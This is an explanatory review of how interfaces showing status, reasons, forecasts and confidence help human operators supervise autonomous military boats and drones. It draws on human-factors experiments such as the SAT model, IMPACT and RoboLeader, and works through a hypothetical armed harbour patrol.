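# Explanation and confidence displays for human operators of autonomous military systems

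## Operators, controllers and the task of supervision

Armed forces use software to steer drones and boats, to point sensors and, in some systems, to pick out targets and aim weapons. The people responsible for these systems are often far away and follow events on a screen. That screen and its controls make up the human–machine interface. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) argues that the interface matters for control because it lets a person watch what the system does, and switch it off or take over when it goes wrong.

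An ordinary interface shows a map, some video and the state of the machinery. An explanation display adds information about why the software chose one action over another. A confidence display adds the software's estimate of the probability that its judgement is correct. Designers hope both will help a person decide, often quickly, whether to let the system continue.

### The harbour case

In a hypothetical example, six uncrewed patrol boats guard a harbour with two entrances, a ferry lane and a fuel pier. Each carries radar, cameras, a loudspeaker, a searchlight and a mounted machine gun. An AI program, the controller, chooses or proposes what the boats do. It classifies every contact (anything the sensors pick up on the water) as harmless, unknown or suspicious, plans the boats' routes, and proposes a response, which may be to follow the contact, hail it, block its path or fire on it.

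One operator supervises all six boats from a room ashore and can direct, approve or stop their actions. A different officer, the commander, authorised the patrol and is responsible for it. Before the watch began, the commander set the patrol area and decided which responses the controller may start without approval. The commander may well be asleep when a contact appears, so the operator has to judge it. The commander had to judge beforehand how the boats would behave with that operator, in those waters and in the conditions expected that night.

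The commander set different control arrangements for the machine gun and for pursuit. The operator is *in the loop* for the gun, which fires only with approval, and *on the loop* for pursuit, which means the boat follows a contact unless the operator stops it. If the operator does nothing for thirty seconds, the gun does not fire and the pursuit goes ahead. An operator who is unsure which arrangement applies therefore cannot predict the result of doing nothing.

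The US Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) describes an October 2016 demonstration in the lower Chesapeake Bay, in which the office assigned a group of uncrewed boats an area of open water to patrol. When an unknown vessel entered the area, the boats' software chose which of them would approach it and classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious. Other boats helped track it while the rest kept patrolling. A human supervisor received status updates.

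Singapore's navy has had uncrewed patrol boats on operations since January 2025. According to Singapore's Ministry of Defence, in *The Republic of Singapore Navy's Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised*, the boats steer themselves through a strait that more than 1,000 vessels use each day, while people ashore operate the audio warnings and other operational systems. Each boat takes two remote operators, one to plan the patrol and one to control the weapons, according to the Singaporean military magazine Defence Pioneer (2021), writing before the boats entered service. The invented harbour has one person for six boats, and most of the difficulty comes from that ratio.

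### Autonomy in the vehicle and autonomy in the fleet

Vehicle-level autonomy is software that runs a single boat. It holds a course, avoids collisions and may also recognise objects. Fleet-level autonomy is software that divides tasks among many boats. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make the same distinction in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and call the upper level orchestration. This software merges intelligence feeds into a common picture, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and assigns tasks. They expect it eventually to select targets as well, and want the Pentagon to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, to include such software.

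An operator can usually understand vehicle-level autonomy by watching the vehicle. The collision-avoidance software on Singapore's boats uses fixed rules and follows the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, so a boat responds to traffic much as a crewed vessel would. When a boat turns as a ferry crosses its path, anyone watching can tell that it is avoiding the ferry.

With fleet-level autonomy, a boat may move because of something on the far side of the harbour. Suppose that at 02:40 the radar picks up a small boat with no identification signal, 1.5 nautical miles from the fuel pier and heading towards it at 20 knots. Boat 2 is nearest, but it is already following another contact. The controller sends Boat 4 instead and moves Boat 5 to fill the gap. This leaves the north entrance with no boat nearby for six minutes.

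The six video feeds show two boats changing course and a third continuing as before, but they don't show the most important decision, which was to leave the north entrance unguarded. To see that, the operator needs a display of all the tasks, which boat has each one, and which are unassigned. A single mistake can also affect several boats. If Boat 2 is trailing a harmless fishing boat because the controller wrongly labelled it suspicious, that error also explains why Boat 4 is moving and why the entrance is unguarded, and the operator won't find it by studying Boat 4.

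Giving up fleet-level software would restore the simple view but require more people. CSIS analysts count three to six people in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone, and they see software as the only way to reduce that number.

### What is in use in late 2026

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes software, already in use in Ukraine, that directs a whole group of drones for one operator on the narrow task of carrying cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between drones with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. Cargo delivery is a forgiving first use because the software does not have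 to identify who is a threat.

CSIS says no one has fielded a single weapon with full autonomy, from receiving a goal to choosing how to strike, though Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are routine in Ukraine. The United States is further along in buying uncrewed vehicles than in directing them together. Its navy ordered 30 medium uncrewed vessels in September 2026 (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*). In October an uncrewed vessel deployed with one of its carrier groups for the first time, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, but the navy has not disclosed which vessel or what it carried. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is meant to let one person direct a mixed fleet across several domains, as the harbour operator does. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances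 Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the programme opened a competition for industry in January and had not published results as of November.

Gilissen (2026) writes in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* that the civilian offshore industry is also moving from one operator per vessel to one operator overseeing several, though this shift is only beginning.

### Awareness and reliance

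The operator has to maintain situation awareness throughout. The standard definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided it into three levels, and Puscas applies it to weapons. The first level is perceiving what is there, in this case a small boat moving at 20 knots with no identification signal. The second is understanding what it means, here that the boat is outside the ferry lane and pointed at the fuel pier. The third is anticipating what comes next, here that the boat will cover the remaining mile and a half in four and a half minutes. The operator also needs all three levels of awareness for friendly forces, because where Boat 4 will be in two minutes matters as much as where the intruder will be.

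A display can give operators plenty of information (the first level) and still lead them to misunderstand it (the second). In 1988 the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Puscas, a cluttered and badly designed display gave them the false impression that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and overconfidence in the ship's combat system kept them from challenging its identification of the aircraft.

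Operators also lose awareness when nothing is wrong. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which adding autonomy and making it more reliable leaves the people overseeing it less aware of the situation and less able to take over. *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, also by Endsley, lists several causes. People monitor poorly over long periods, and worse when they trust what they are watching. They lose feedback, as when a helmsman who could feel the tide becomes an operator who sees a dot. They also process information passively. An operator who watched software choose a route has to reconstruct the reasons for it, possibly in a hurry, instead of remembering them from having made the choice.

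The first volume of a U.S. Air Force study of autonomy, drawing on about four decades of experience, makes the same point about awareness. It adds that automation can increase mental workload, because the operator must deal with a more complicated machine.

Singapore's boats have operated autonomously at sea for over 1,000 hours, and the country's Ministry of Defence says nobody needed to intervene during that time. This is a good record for the navigation software, but it also means that those hours gave the operators no practice at stepping in when the software fails.

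Better displays may only partly help here. One expert whom Puscas interviewed described command centres where nothing happens for a long time and then something does, and thought it hard to get one's bearings again "no matter how good the interface is". In another of the interviews, Endsley suggested giving operators meaningful work during the watch. That depends on how a navy divides up the job, which has to be settled before deciding what to put on the screen.

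A good display should also support appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If the controller classifies 200 contacts in a night and gets 190 right, an operator who approves everything will be right 95 per cent of the time but catch none of the ten errors. A more sceptical operator who rejects twenty classifications at random will, on average, catch one error and reject nineteen correct classifications. Trusting the system more or less across the board therefore helps little. The operator needs information that distinguishes the errors from the correct classifications, and needs to use it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence, makes operators less likely to do so.

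### What the operator needs to know

Much of the work on explaining AI serves developers, whose problem differs from the operator's. A developer who wants to know why the classifier confuses fishing boats with attack craft in heavy rain can read logs, compare thousands of past cases and wait until next week for an answer. The operator at 02:40 wants to know whether this contact is one of those confusions, and the camera may show little more than spray and a dark hull. If Boat 4 needs two minutes to get in the intruder's way, the operator has two and a half minutes to notice, understand and decide, while five other boats are still moving.

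An opponent may also be trying to deceive the operator. The small boat could be a decoy sent to draw patrols away from the north entrance, and a vessel that does broadcast an identity may be broadcasting a false one. An opponent can also exploit the defender's own sensors. *Autonomous Vehicles Solve (and Create) Problems for Ports* (Laursen, 2026) notes that when Ukraine's security service reported an underwater drone strike on a Russian submarine at Novorossiysk in December 2025, someone had probably hacked the harbour cameras, which supplied live pictures of the attack. An opponent who learns what the classifier looks for will change tactics. Recorded test data do not include that response, so an error rate that a developer measured last month may be a poor guide to current performance.

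For these reasons, developers' tools cannot be given to operators unchanged. CSIS mentions companies whose software traces how a model reached a decision and lets the people responsible for a mission define good performance before deployment. Such software is useful to a commander deciding whether to send the boats out, but the operator has no time to read a trace. Puscas describes an older version of the same mismatch, in which interfaces showed what the system's engineers thought essential. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera", putting it where the mission required, and had little interest in managing the aircraft's roll and pitch. Designers responded with controls that did not require operators to fly the aircraft themselves.

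It would be a mistake to conclude that the display should simply show less. Many specialists Puscas cites object that a clean screen hides a system's complexity without reducing it, and the uncovered north entrance is just the kind of thing that a tidy map leaves out. What to show depends on the decision the operator faces. For the contact at 02:40 that comes to five kinds of information:

1. Status is where the boats and contacts are, what each boat is doing, and whether its sensors, engine and radio link are working.
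2. Reasons are what led the controller to call this contact suspicious and to send Boat 4 when Boat 2 was closer.
3. Confidence is the controller's estimate of the probability that "suspicious" is the correct label.
4. Limits of authority are the bounds on what the boats may do without a person's decision, such as following a contact but not firing on it.
5. A request for decision puts a specific choice to the operator, with the time left to make it and what the boats will do if no answer comes.

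## Showing what the system is doing, why, and what it expects

The model that experimenters use most often to design status and explanation displays is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) introduced the model, which sets out what software must show for an operator to reach each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. "Agent" is the researchers' word for the controller.

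Level 1 covers the controller's current state, its goal and the actions it is taking or proposes to take. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the limits the controller had to work within, such as fuel, terrain or a vehicle's equipment. Level 3 covers what the controller expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain those forecasts are. The intruder in the harbour might appear like this:

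| SAT level | On the screen at 02:40 |
|---|---|
| 1. Status | Boat 4 is intercepting Contact 17. Boat 5 is moving into Boat 4's area. Boat 2 is still following Contact 12. |
| 2. Reasons | Contact 17 is suspicious: no identification signal, outside the ferry lane, heading for the fuel pier at 20 knots. Boat 4 is going because Boat 2, though nearer, is busy with Contact 12. |
| 3. Forecast | Boat 4 crosses Contact 17's path at 02:42. Contact 17 reaches the pier at 02:44:30 if it holds its course. No boat covers the north entrance until 02:46. Uncertain: spray blocks the camera, so the label rests on radar alone. |

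If the display shows only the status, the operator sees a more distant boat set off towards the intruder instead of the nearest one, and may well think the controller has made a mistake. The reasons explain this choice, and the operator can correct them if they are wrong. If the harbour master has just telephoned to say that Contact 12 is a local fishing boat, the operator can release Boat 2, which will reach the intruder sooner. The forecast shows the gap at the north entrance.

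Endsley's levels build on one another, because people can't anticipate events they haven't understood. The SAT levels are more independent. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator short of time might manage with just the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons. That design is plausible, but the army laboratory's main experiments didn't test it because they added the levels in order.

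*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) revised the model so that the operator and the controller give each other their goals, reasons and expectations, and both keep track of who is responsible for which task. In the harbour, the operator would mark Contact 12 as harmless and the controller would plan again. The revised model also includes the effects of the levels on each other. A new plan changes which constraints matter, and that changes the forecast. A display therefore has to update all three levels together, or the operator may read a new plan beside an old forecast. The two-way exchange was largely a proposal, and the experiments that the paper reviews mostly tested information passing from the software to the person.

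### The status display

A basic status display gives five facts about each boat: its mode, its task, its next action, the age of the data and the health of the radio link. A boat's mode is the set of rules it is currently following, such as steering itself or waiting for a person to steer it. At 02:41, three of the six boats might look like this:

| Boat | Mode | Task | Next action | Age of data | Link |
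|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Manual | None | Holds present course | 1 second | Good |
| 4 | Automatic | Intercept Contact 17 | Hails at 02:42 | 2 seconds | Good |
| 6 | Automatic | Patrol south entrance | Turns at the outer buoy | 3 minutes | Lost |

Ten minutes earlier, the operator took manual control of Boat 3 to steer it round some floating timber. Then the telephone rang, and the operator never handed the boat back. On the map, Boat 3 still moves and looks like the others. The operator sees that it could soon reach the north entrance and assumes that the controller will use it to fill the gap. The controller can't, because Boat 3 is still under manual control. The operator has made a mode error by expecting the boat to behave as it would in a mode it has left.

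A small label reading "manual" may not prevent the mistake, since the operator has no reason to look at it. The next-action column is more likely to prevent it, because "Holds present course" beside a boat that should be turning towards the entrance contradicts what the operator expects. Designers can also give manual boats a different shape on the map and sound a reminder when nobody has steered one for half a minute.

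The display must also distinguish plans from actions under way. Chen and colleagues describe FLEX-IT, a prototype control station for uncrewed vehicles. It draws a proposed route as a dashed line and makes the line solid once the operator confirms the route.

Boat 6's link failed at 02:38, and the map still shows it at its last reported position. At 12 knots, it has since travelled more than half a nautical mile. An operator who counts on it to block the south entrance is relying on a boat that is not where the map shows it. The positions of fast contacts become outdated sooner. An intruder at 20 knots covers a quarter of a nautical mile in 45 seconds.

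Link health and data age need separate columns because a good link can carry old data. Boat 5 may report every second over a perfect connection but still send an intruder position that Boat 1's radar measured 50 seconds ago. The operator needs to know how long ago a sensor last detected the intruder.

Even then, the operator has to work out how far the contact could have moved in that time. A display can show this by drawing a circle round the last known position and expanding its radius at the contact's top speed. Rovira and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues summarise, tried a coarser method on a planning aid, colouring each piece of background information green, yellow or red according to its reliability, which fell as the information aged or sensing conditions worsened. Under heavy demands, performance fell less among participants who had this reliability information than among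 those who did not.

### Summarising many vehicles

Reading six rows takes time that the operator may not have. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes simulated surveillance missions in which one operator controlled four vehicles that faced no opposition. Workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered, particularly when the operator had to communicate.

Designers have tried to save time by putting several facts into one symbol. In a design by Kilgore and Voshell that Chen and colleagues reproduce, an icon's size shows how soon the vehicle could reach the target, and its opacity shows how well it suits the task. On the harbour map, Boat 2 would appear large because it is close to the intruder and faint because it is poorly suited to the task, so the operator could quickly see why Boat 4 was chosen. The same designers drew fuel as a block of small squares,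 coloured according to which plan will use them, with a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. If a new plan would take the fuel below that line, the squares beyond it turn red.

De Visser and colleagues put five kinds of evidence about risk and trustworthiness into a single icon. Chen and colleagues objected that operators would have to memorise too many combinations and that two different states could look nearly identical.

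Fading causes a similar problem. Kilgore and Voshell fade a vehicle that doesn't suit the task, while several displays built on the SAT model fade an icon to show uncertainty. A designer could just as naturally fade a boat whose position is out of date. An operator who sees a faint Boat 6 then has to guess whether it is unsuitable, uncertain or out of contact, so each condition needs its own mark.

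A summary organised by boat can also leave out facts about the harbour. At 02:41 the line "five of six boats in contact" is true and reassuring, but no boat is covering the north entrance. A short list of places, with the boat covering each one and the time until cover returns, would show the gap immediately.

### Counting good and bad decisions separately

Experimenters need to count separately how often operators accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice, because operators who approve everything can still score well. Chen and colleagues add an outcome that simple counts miss, in which the operator is right to override the controller but makes the wrong correction. For example, the harbour operator might hold back Boat 4 and send Boat 6, not realising that Boat 6's link is down.

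They also warn against treating trust as the goal, because a clear view of an unreliable controller ought to lower the operator's trust in it. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a study by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated drone swarm. Trust that came from the swarm's reliability made participants rely on it more, while trust that came from transparency increased the number of correct rejections.

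### IMPACT: choosing between two plans

IMPACT was a US Department of Defense project to help one person direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. The operator chooses a "play", a template for a task such as searching a route with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles, and the software works out the details. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of a laboratory version in which college students defended a base. For each mission, the software offered two plans and recommended one. To help them judge the recommendation, the students also received intelligence messages about patrols, vehicle condition and the commander's wishes, though only some were relevant.

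The researchers compared three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. Another added reasons, in text and in a wheel whose wedges showed how speed, coverage and vehicle capability counted towards the choice. The most detailed also showed forecasts and uncertainty, by making some wedges and vehicle icons semi-transparent and adding statements such as a warning that the effect of fog on speed was unknown.

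*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports that students accepted good recommendations 87 per cent of the time when they saw reasons as well as plans, about eleven points more than with the plans alone. Adding uncertainty raised the rate to 89 per cent, which was not a reliable difference. Yet *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that students were best at telling good recommendations from bad ones with the fullest display. The uncertainty information must therefore have helped mainly with rejecting bad plans. Neither response time nor workload increased. Bhaskara notes that trust in the software rose only once the display included uncertainty.

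The fullest display had added forecasts and uncertainty together, so a follow-up, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), separated them. It used a similar base-defence task in which the software's recommendation was wrong in three of eight missions. Everyone saw the plans and the reasons for them. The experimenters then added forecasts, and after that a statement of uncertainty, which described what information the software lacked and what it had assumed instead. In one mission, it was uncertain how long a search for a man would take, and the software assumed he would be found quickly.

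Performance was again best with the fullest display, and workload again stayed level. Trust in the software's ability to analyse information increased with the higher levels. But this time students took significantly longer to respond as the display grew, probably because they had more to read. Bhaskara adds that they rated the display less usable once it included uncertainty. A designer who relied only on those ratings would have removed the uncertainty information, even though students performed best with it.

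The extra reading time matters in the harbour, where the operator has only about two and a half minutes, but the statement of assumptions may still be worth reading. "Assumes Contact 17 holds its course" draws attention to what the whole interception plan depends on, and the operator can check it against the radar track.

### Two experiments with a robot carrier

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers on foot. It chooses its own actions, such as going round an obstacle or seeking cover, so the soldiers have to understand what it is doing even though they don't approve each step. Their role is closer to the operator's in the harbour boats' pursuit, which is on the loop, than to the operator's in IMPACT's two-plan choices.

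*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared three displays using 45 students, with 15 assigned to each display. The first showed only the robot's current resources, such as battery and communications. The second added coloured zones for shelling, radio jamming and difficult ground, which explained why the resources changed. The third also added forecasts of the resources at journey's end and marks for uncertain information. All the students watched six scenarios and answered questions about what was happening. They made no decisions for the robot, so the experiment did not test how the displays affect whether people accept or reject advice.

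The three groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent on the questions that all of them could answer from their displays. A combined statistical test showed some effect of the display, but comparisons between individual groups showed none. The largest gap was on a question left out of these averages, which asked why resources had fallen. Students with the plain display, which did not contain the answer, scored 31 per cent, against 86 and 79 per cent for the other groups. Some apparent gains in awareness may therefore mean only that people can report what is on the screen.

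Workload did not differ reliably between the groups. On one trust questionnaire, given before and after the task, only the middle group's score rose, from 57 to 61. Another questionnaire showed no such effect.

In a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, summarised in the 2018 SAT paper, each participant used all four versions of a richer display. The first showed the robot's status. The second added its main reason for acting, the third its forecasts, and the fourth its uncertainty. Participants also watched a virtual landscape for threats, and the experimenters periodically asked them about the robot's present state, its reasons and its future.

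Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display showed forecasts as well as reasons than when it showed reasons without forecasts. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Also showing uncertainty brought no further improvement. Trust was highest with forecasts and fell slightly, though not reliably, when uncertainty was added. Workload did not change.

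Selkowitz and colleagues compared each person with themselves, which removes much of the variation between people. Boyce and colleagues compared groups of 15 different students, a design that could easily miss an effect as small as the one in Selkowitz's study. The weak result from Boyce and colleagues is therefore poor evidence against forecasts, although it suggests that any benefit to someone who is only watching is small.

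### RoboLeader: when extra information hurts

Automation bias was clearest in experiments with RoboLeader, software that recommends route changes for a convoy. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments, each with 60 participants in groups of 20. Participants guided a crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone through a simulated city while watching the cameras for threats and answering messages from their commander.

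RoboLeader recommended 18 detours over three half-hour missions, and six of them were wrong. Participants could identify these from the messages of the commander, who reported, for example, that a danger on the original route had passed.

One group received the bare recommendation to change route. Another also received the reason, such as dense fog ahead. The last group received the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind it, for example one hour. In the first experiment the map showed hazards only on the original route. In the second it showed hazards on both routes, and RoboLeader's explanations were longer, with a weight for each hazard. The averages were as follows:

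| Experiment and display | Bad advice accepted (of 6) | Good advice rejected (of 12) | Decision time (seconds) | Trust (scale 12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: no reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 7.6 | 58.6 |
| First: reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 7.5 | 54.4 |
| First: reason and report age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 8.1 | 61.6 |
| Second: no reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 10.9 | 51.0 |
| Second: reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 12.5 | 51.8 |
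| Second: reason and report age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 12.5 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, a few words of explanation cut acceptance of bad advice by about two-thirds without reliably increasing rejection of good advice. Eight people accepted all six bad recommendations, and six of those eight had received no explanation. The explanation probably helped because participants could check it against other information, such as a message that the fog had cleared. That message contradicts "dense fog ahead" but not a bare recommendation to "change route."

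Adding the report's age undid most of the gain. Wright and colleagues suggest that the additional information overwhelmed participants or left them unsure how to interpret it. The second explanation is better, because overall workload did not differ reliably between the groups, and participants who saw the age reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason. Nobody had told them whether a one-hour-old report of fog was still valid, and they seem to have resolved their uncertainty by deferring to RoboLeader.

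This result is a problem for status displays, which need to show the age of their data. It supports the growing circle over the bare number of seconds, because the circle shows what the age means for the decision, whereas a figure such as "1 hour" leaves the operator to work that out. But Wright and colleagues did not test a circle or any other way of showing age, so their result doesn't establish that such a display would work.

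The group that made the best decisions had the lowest trust, although the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the report-age group. In IMPACT, by contrast, trust and performance rose together. A rise in trust therefore can't be used as a measure of performance.

In the second experiment, giving reasons did not significantly change how often participants accepted bad recommendations or rejected good ones. Participants could see the hazards on both routes, and even those given no reasons caught five of the six bad recommendations, which left little room for improvement. They also rejected nearly four of the 12 good ones. Participants whose questionnaire answers showed a greater tendency towards complacency chose worse routes.

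The total number of correct decisions does not show this change. Without reasons, the totals were similar, at 14.1 out of 18 in the first experiment and 13.2 in the second, but one group's errors were mostly wrong acceptances and the other's were mostly wrong rejections. In the harbour, wrongly accepting a request to fire could kill a fishing crew, and wrongly rejecting a pursuit could let an attacker reach the fuel pier. A navy choosing between displays needs the numbers of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each type of decision.

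### Is more transparency better?

Bhaskara reviewed five sets of experiments, including IMPACT, the Autonomous Squad Member and RoboLeader. Showing operators the system's reasons generally improved performance. Adding further information sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made performance worse. The evidence did not settle how much information an operator should see, or what kind.

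van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, cast a wider net. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments, about half of them military. The overall trend favoured transparency. They found promising effects on awareness and performance, at no cost in workload, when people responded to the software's proposals or supervised it. They did not extend that conclusion to people who only monitor, which fits the weak result from Boyce and colleagues.

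The review counts how many experiments found an improvement, a decline or no effect. It does not combine the sizes of the effects, so it can't show how much a given layer helps. It also excluded technical reports, the form in which Boyce and colleagues published their result. If experiments that find no improvement are less likely to be published in journals, the overall trend will look better than it is.

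Many of the results also come from the same group of researchers. Jessie Chen, who led the work on the SAT model, is an author of the IMPACT, RoboLeader and three-group robot studies. More recent work from Australia is useful partly because it comes from a different group. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission with software advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. They used the advice more accurately when they saw how the software had made its calculations and what it projected. A separate display of the software's confidence did not help.

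That experiment compared Level 1 with all three levels together, so it can't show whether the reasons or the forecasts made the difference. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 experiment with a similar task, also combines them, but in one condition participants choose how much detail to see for each decision.

"More transparency" has also meant different things across studies, so counting layers treats different kinds of information as equal. In IMPACT, the top layer showed uncertainty, while in RoboLeader it showed the age of a report. In an air traffic study by Bass and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite, showing uncertainty graphically helped, but adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

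Showing operators more information can increase their workload. Helldin and colleagues studied people classifying targets with an automated aid, a task similar to the harbour operator's. The 2018 SAT paper reports that information about the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty improved participants' classifications but increased their workload and slowed their decisions.

The evidence most strongly supports giving the operator a short reason that they can check against another source. An example is "Suspicious because it has no identification signal and is outside the ferry lane", which the operator can check by calling the harbour master. The evidence for forecasts is fairly good, and in the harbour a forecast is the easiest way to show the uncovered entrance. The display should include other details only if they help operators in a test that counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

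### How far the experiments carry over

Nearly all the participants in the army laboratory's experiments were students or other novices. Those in the first RoboLeader experiment were 21 on average and had about an hour and a half of training. Experienced watch officers might need fewer explanations and know how to interpret an hour-old report. They might also trust their equipment more out of habit.

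The simulators also removed some of the pressure. RoboLeader gave participants 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, then stopped the clock while they decided. Its decision times therefore measure how long people chose to think, but don't show how they would cope with an intruder that keeps moving.

The software in these experiments also made far more mistakes than a navy would want in service. Its advice was wrong about a third of the time in RoboLeader, and in three missions out of eight in the IMPACT follow-up. Researchers need frequent errors to get enough data, which is partly why the Australian experiment set reliability at 75 per cent. That was still above the level, about 70 per cent, at which people become more likely to rely on automation. The harbour controller, by contrast, gets 95 per cent of its labels right. Its operator might go hours without seeing an error, and people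 who have stopped expecting errors may not read the reasons.

Short sessions also don't reproduce a quiet night watch. Across the two RoboLeader experiments, Wright and colleagues dismissed five participants for falling asleep. That was sensible for a study of route choice, but sleepy operators still affect a navy's results.

The explanations were the least realistic part of the experiments. The experimenters wrote RoboLeader's messages in advance, and IMPACT used a simulated planner they could adjust to produce the display they wanted. When RoboLeader gave bad advice, its stated reason pointed to the hazard behind the recommendation, so an attentive participant could find the error. A working controller has to produce its explanations from its own calculations. If it labelled Contact 17 suspicious because of a glitch in the radar data but displayed "no identification signal" as the reason,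 the operator could confirm that reason and approve the wrong response.

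## How explanations are produced and checked

How a controller can explain a decision depends on the software that made it. A route planner usually compares options with a formula that engineers wrote, so they can use the formula to trace why it chose a route. An image classifier learns from examples, and no line of its code defines a fishing boat. Explaining its decisions requires a separate procedure, which can also be wrong.

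### Reading reasons from a planner

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built explanations for a widely used collision-avoidance planner for boats. The planner generates candidate routes by adding fixed changes to the boat's planned course and speed, such as 15 degrees to starboard or two knots slower. It predicts where nearby vessels will go and scores each candidate on seven costs, including collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and departures from the planned course and speed. It chooses the route with the lowest total cost, follows it for five seconds and starts again.

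The simplest explanation display would print those costs, which determined the choice, but an operator can't do much with them. A collision cost of 31 has no unit, and its size depends on how heavily the engineers weighted collisions against delay. Jose and colleagues therefore tied each cost to something sailors already use, with the closest distance between the two vessels for collision risk and the rule number for the regulations.

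Many planners also have constraints, which are limits that rule out an option whatever its cost. These are easier to explain because the software records which limit excluded the option and shows it: "Boat 1 not sent: below fuel reserve."

### Why this route and not that one

Someone who asks why a boat turned usually wants to know why it didn't do what they expected. A contrastive explanation compares the controller's choice with one alternative.

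At 02:40 Boat 4 sets off to intercept Contact 17 while a late ferry approaches from its right. The boat turns 25 degrees to starboard to pass behind the ferry. The operator sees it swing away from the direct line and wonders why it didn't go straight on. Suppose the controller scored the two routes like this, with lower numbers being better:

| Cost | Turn to starboard (chosen) | Straight on (rejected) | Difference |
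|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 4 | 31 | −27 |
| Breach of collision regulations | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Departure from planned course | 8 | 0 | +8 |
| Later arrival | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| Total | 18 | 41 | −23 |

In the method Jose and colleagues use, the software keeps only the costs on which the chosen route did better, here collision risk and the regulations. It picks the one with the largest difference, collision risk. Then it looks up the distance on which that cost is based and fills in a template: "Turning to starboard passes 180 metres from the ferry. Straight on passes 40 metres from it."

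This explanation is short and gives the factor that most influenced the choice of route. But by design it omits every factor on which the chosen route did worse. Boat 4 will arrive 20 seconds later on this route, and with an intruder four and a half minutes from the fuel pier, the operator might prefer to radio the ferry to stop. Adding "arrives 20 seconds later" would let the operator weigh the choice instead of seeing only the reason for it.

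The explanation also depends on which alternative the chosen action is compared with, because a poor alternative makes almost any choice look good. The software in the study takes a type of manoeuvre, such as a port turn or a lower speed, and finds the best-scoring route of that type. The researchers picked the type by hand for each scenario. Fleet-level decisions require comparing whole plans, because sending Boat 2 instead of Boat 4 would also change what Boat 5 does and how long the north entrance stays uncovered.

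### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the situation that would have led to a different decision. To find one, the software alters an input and reruns the planner or classifier, repeating this until the output changes. According to the table, the planner would have chosen the straight route if that route's collision cost had been below 8 and nothing else had changed. The software would search for a ferry position that produces such a cost and display "Would go straight on if the ferry were 200 metres further along."

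The same procedure works on a classifier whose internal workings are unreadable, since it needs only inputs and outputs. For Contact 17 it might yield "Would be labelled unknown below 12 knots." The operator then knows to watch the contact's speed, but an attacker who learns of the threshold also knows how fast to approach. One decision usually has many counterfactuals, so the software needs a rule for choosing among them. Changes that could not happen at sea, such as a ferry sitting on the breakwater, are not useful.

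### The maritime study

Jose and colleagues tested their contrastive display with four experienced mariners, who all held or had held senior deck officers' certificates. Each watched four simulated encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several. The simulated boat was eight metres long and capable of 34 knots, similar to a harbour patrol boat. The map showed the proposed route, the original route and one alternative, with a sentence comparing the proposed route to each of the other two. The software simulated events ahead in five-second steps, so the explanation appeared before the boat began to turn. The mariners could pause and rewind the video before accepting or declining the manoeuvre.

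The four participants rated the explanations as helpful for understanding the system's reasoning and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the display gave them enough information to decide, and their answers also suggested a higher workload. One participant ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the route on the map was clear enough, while another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

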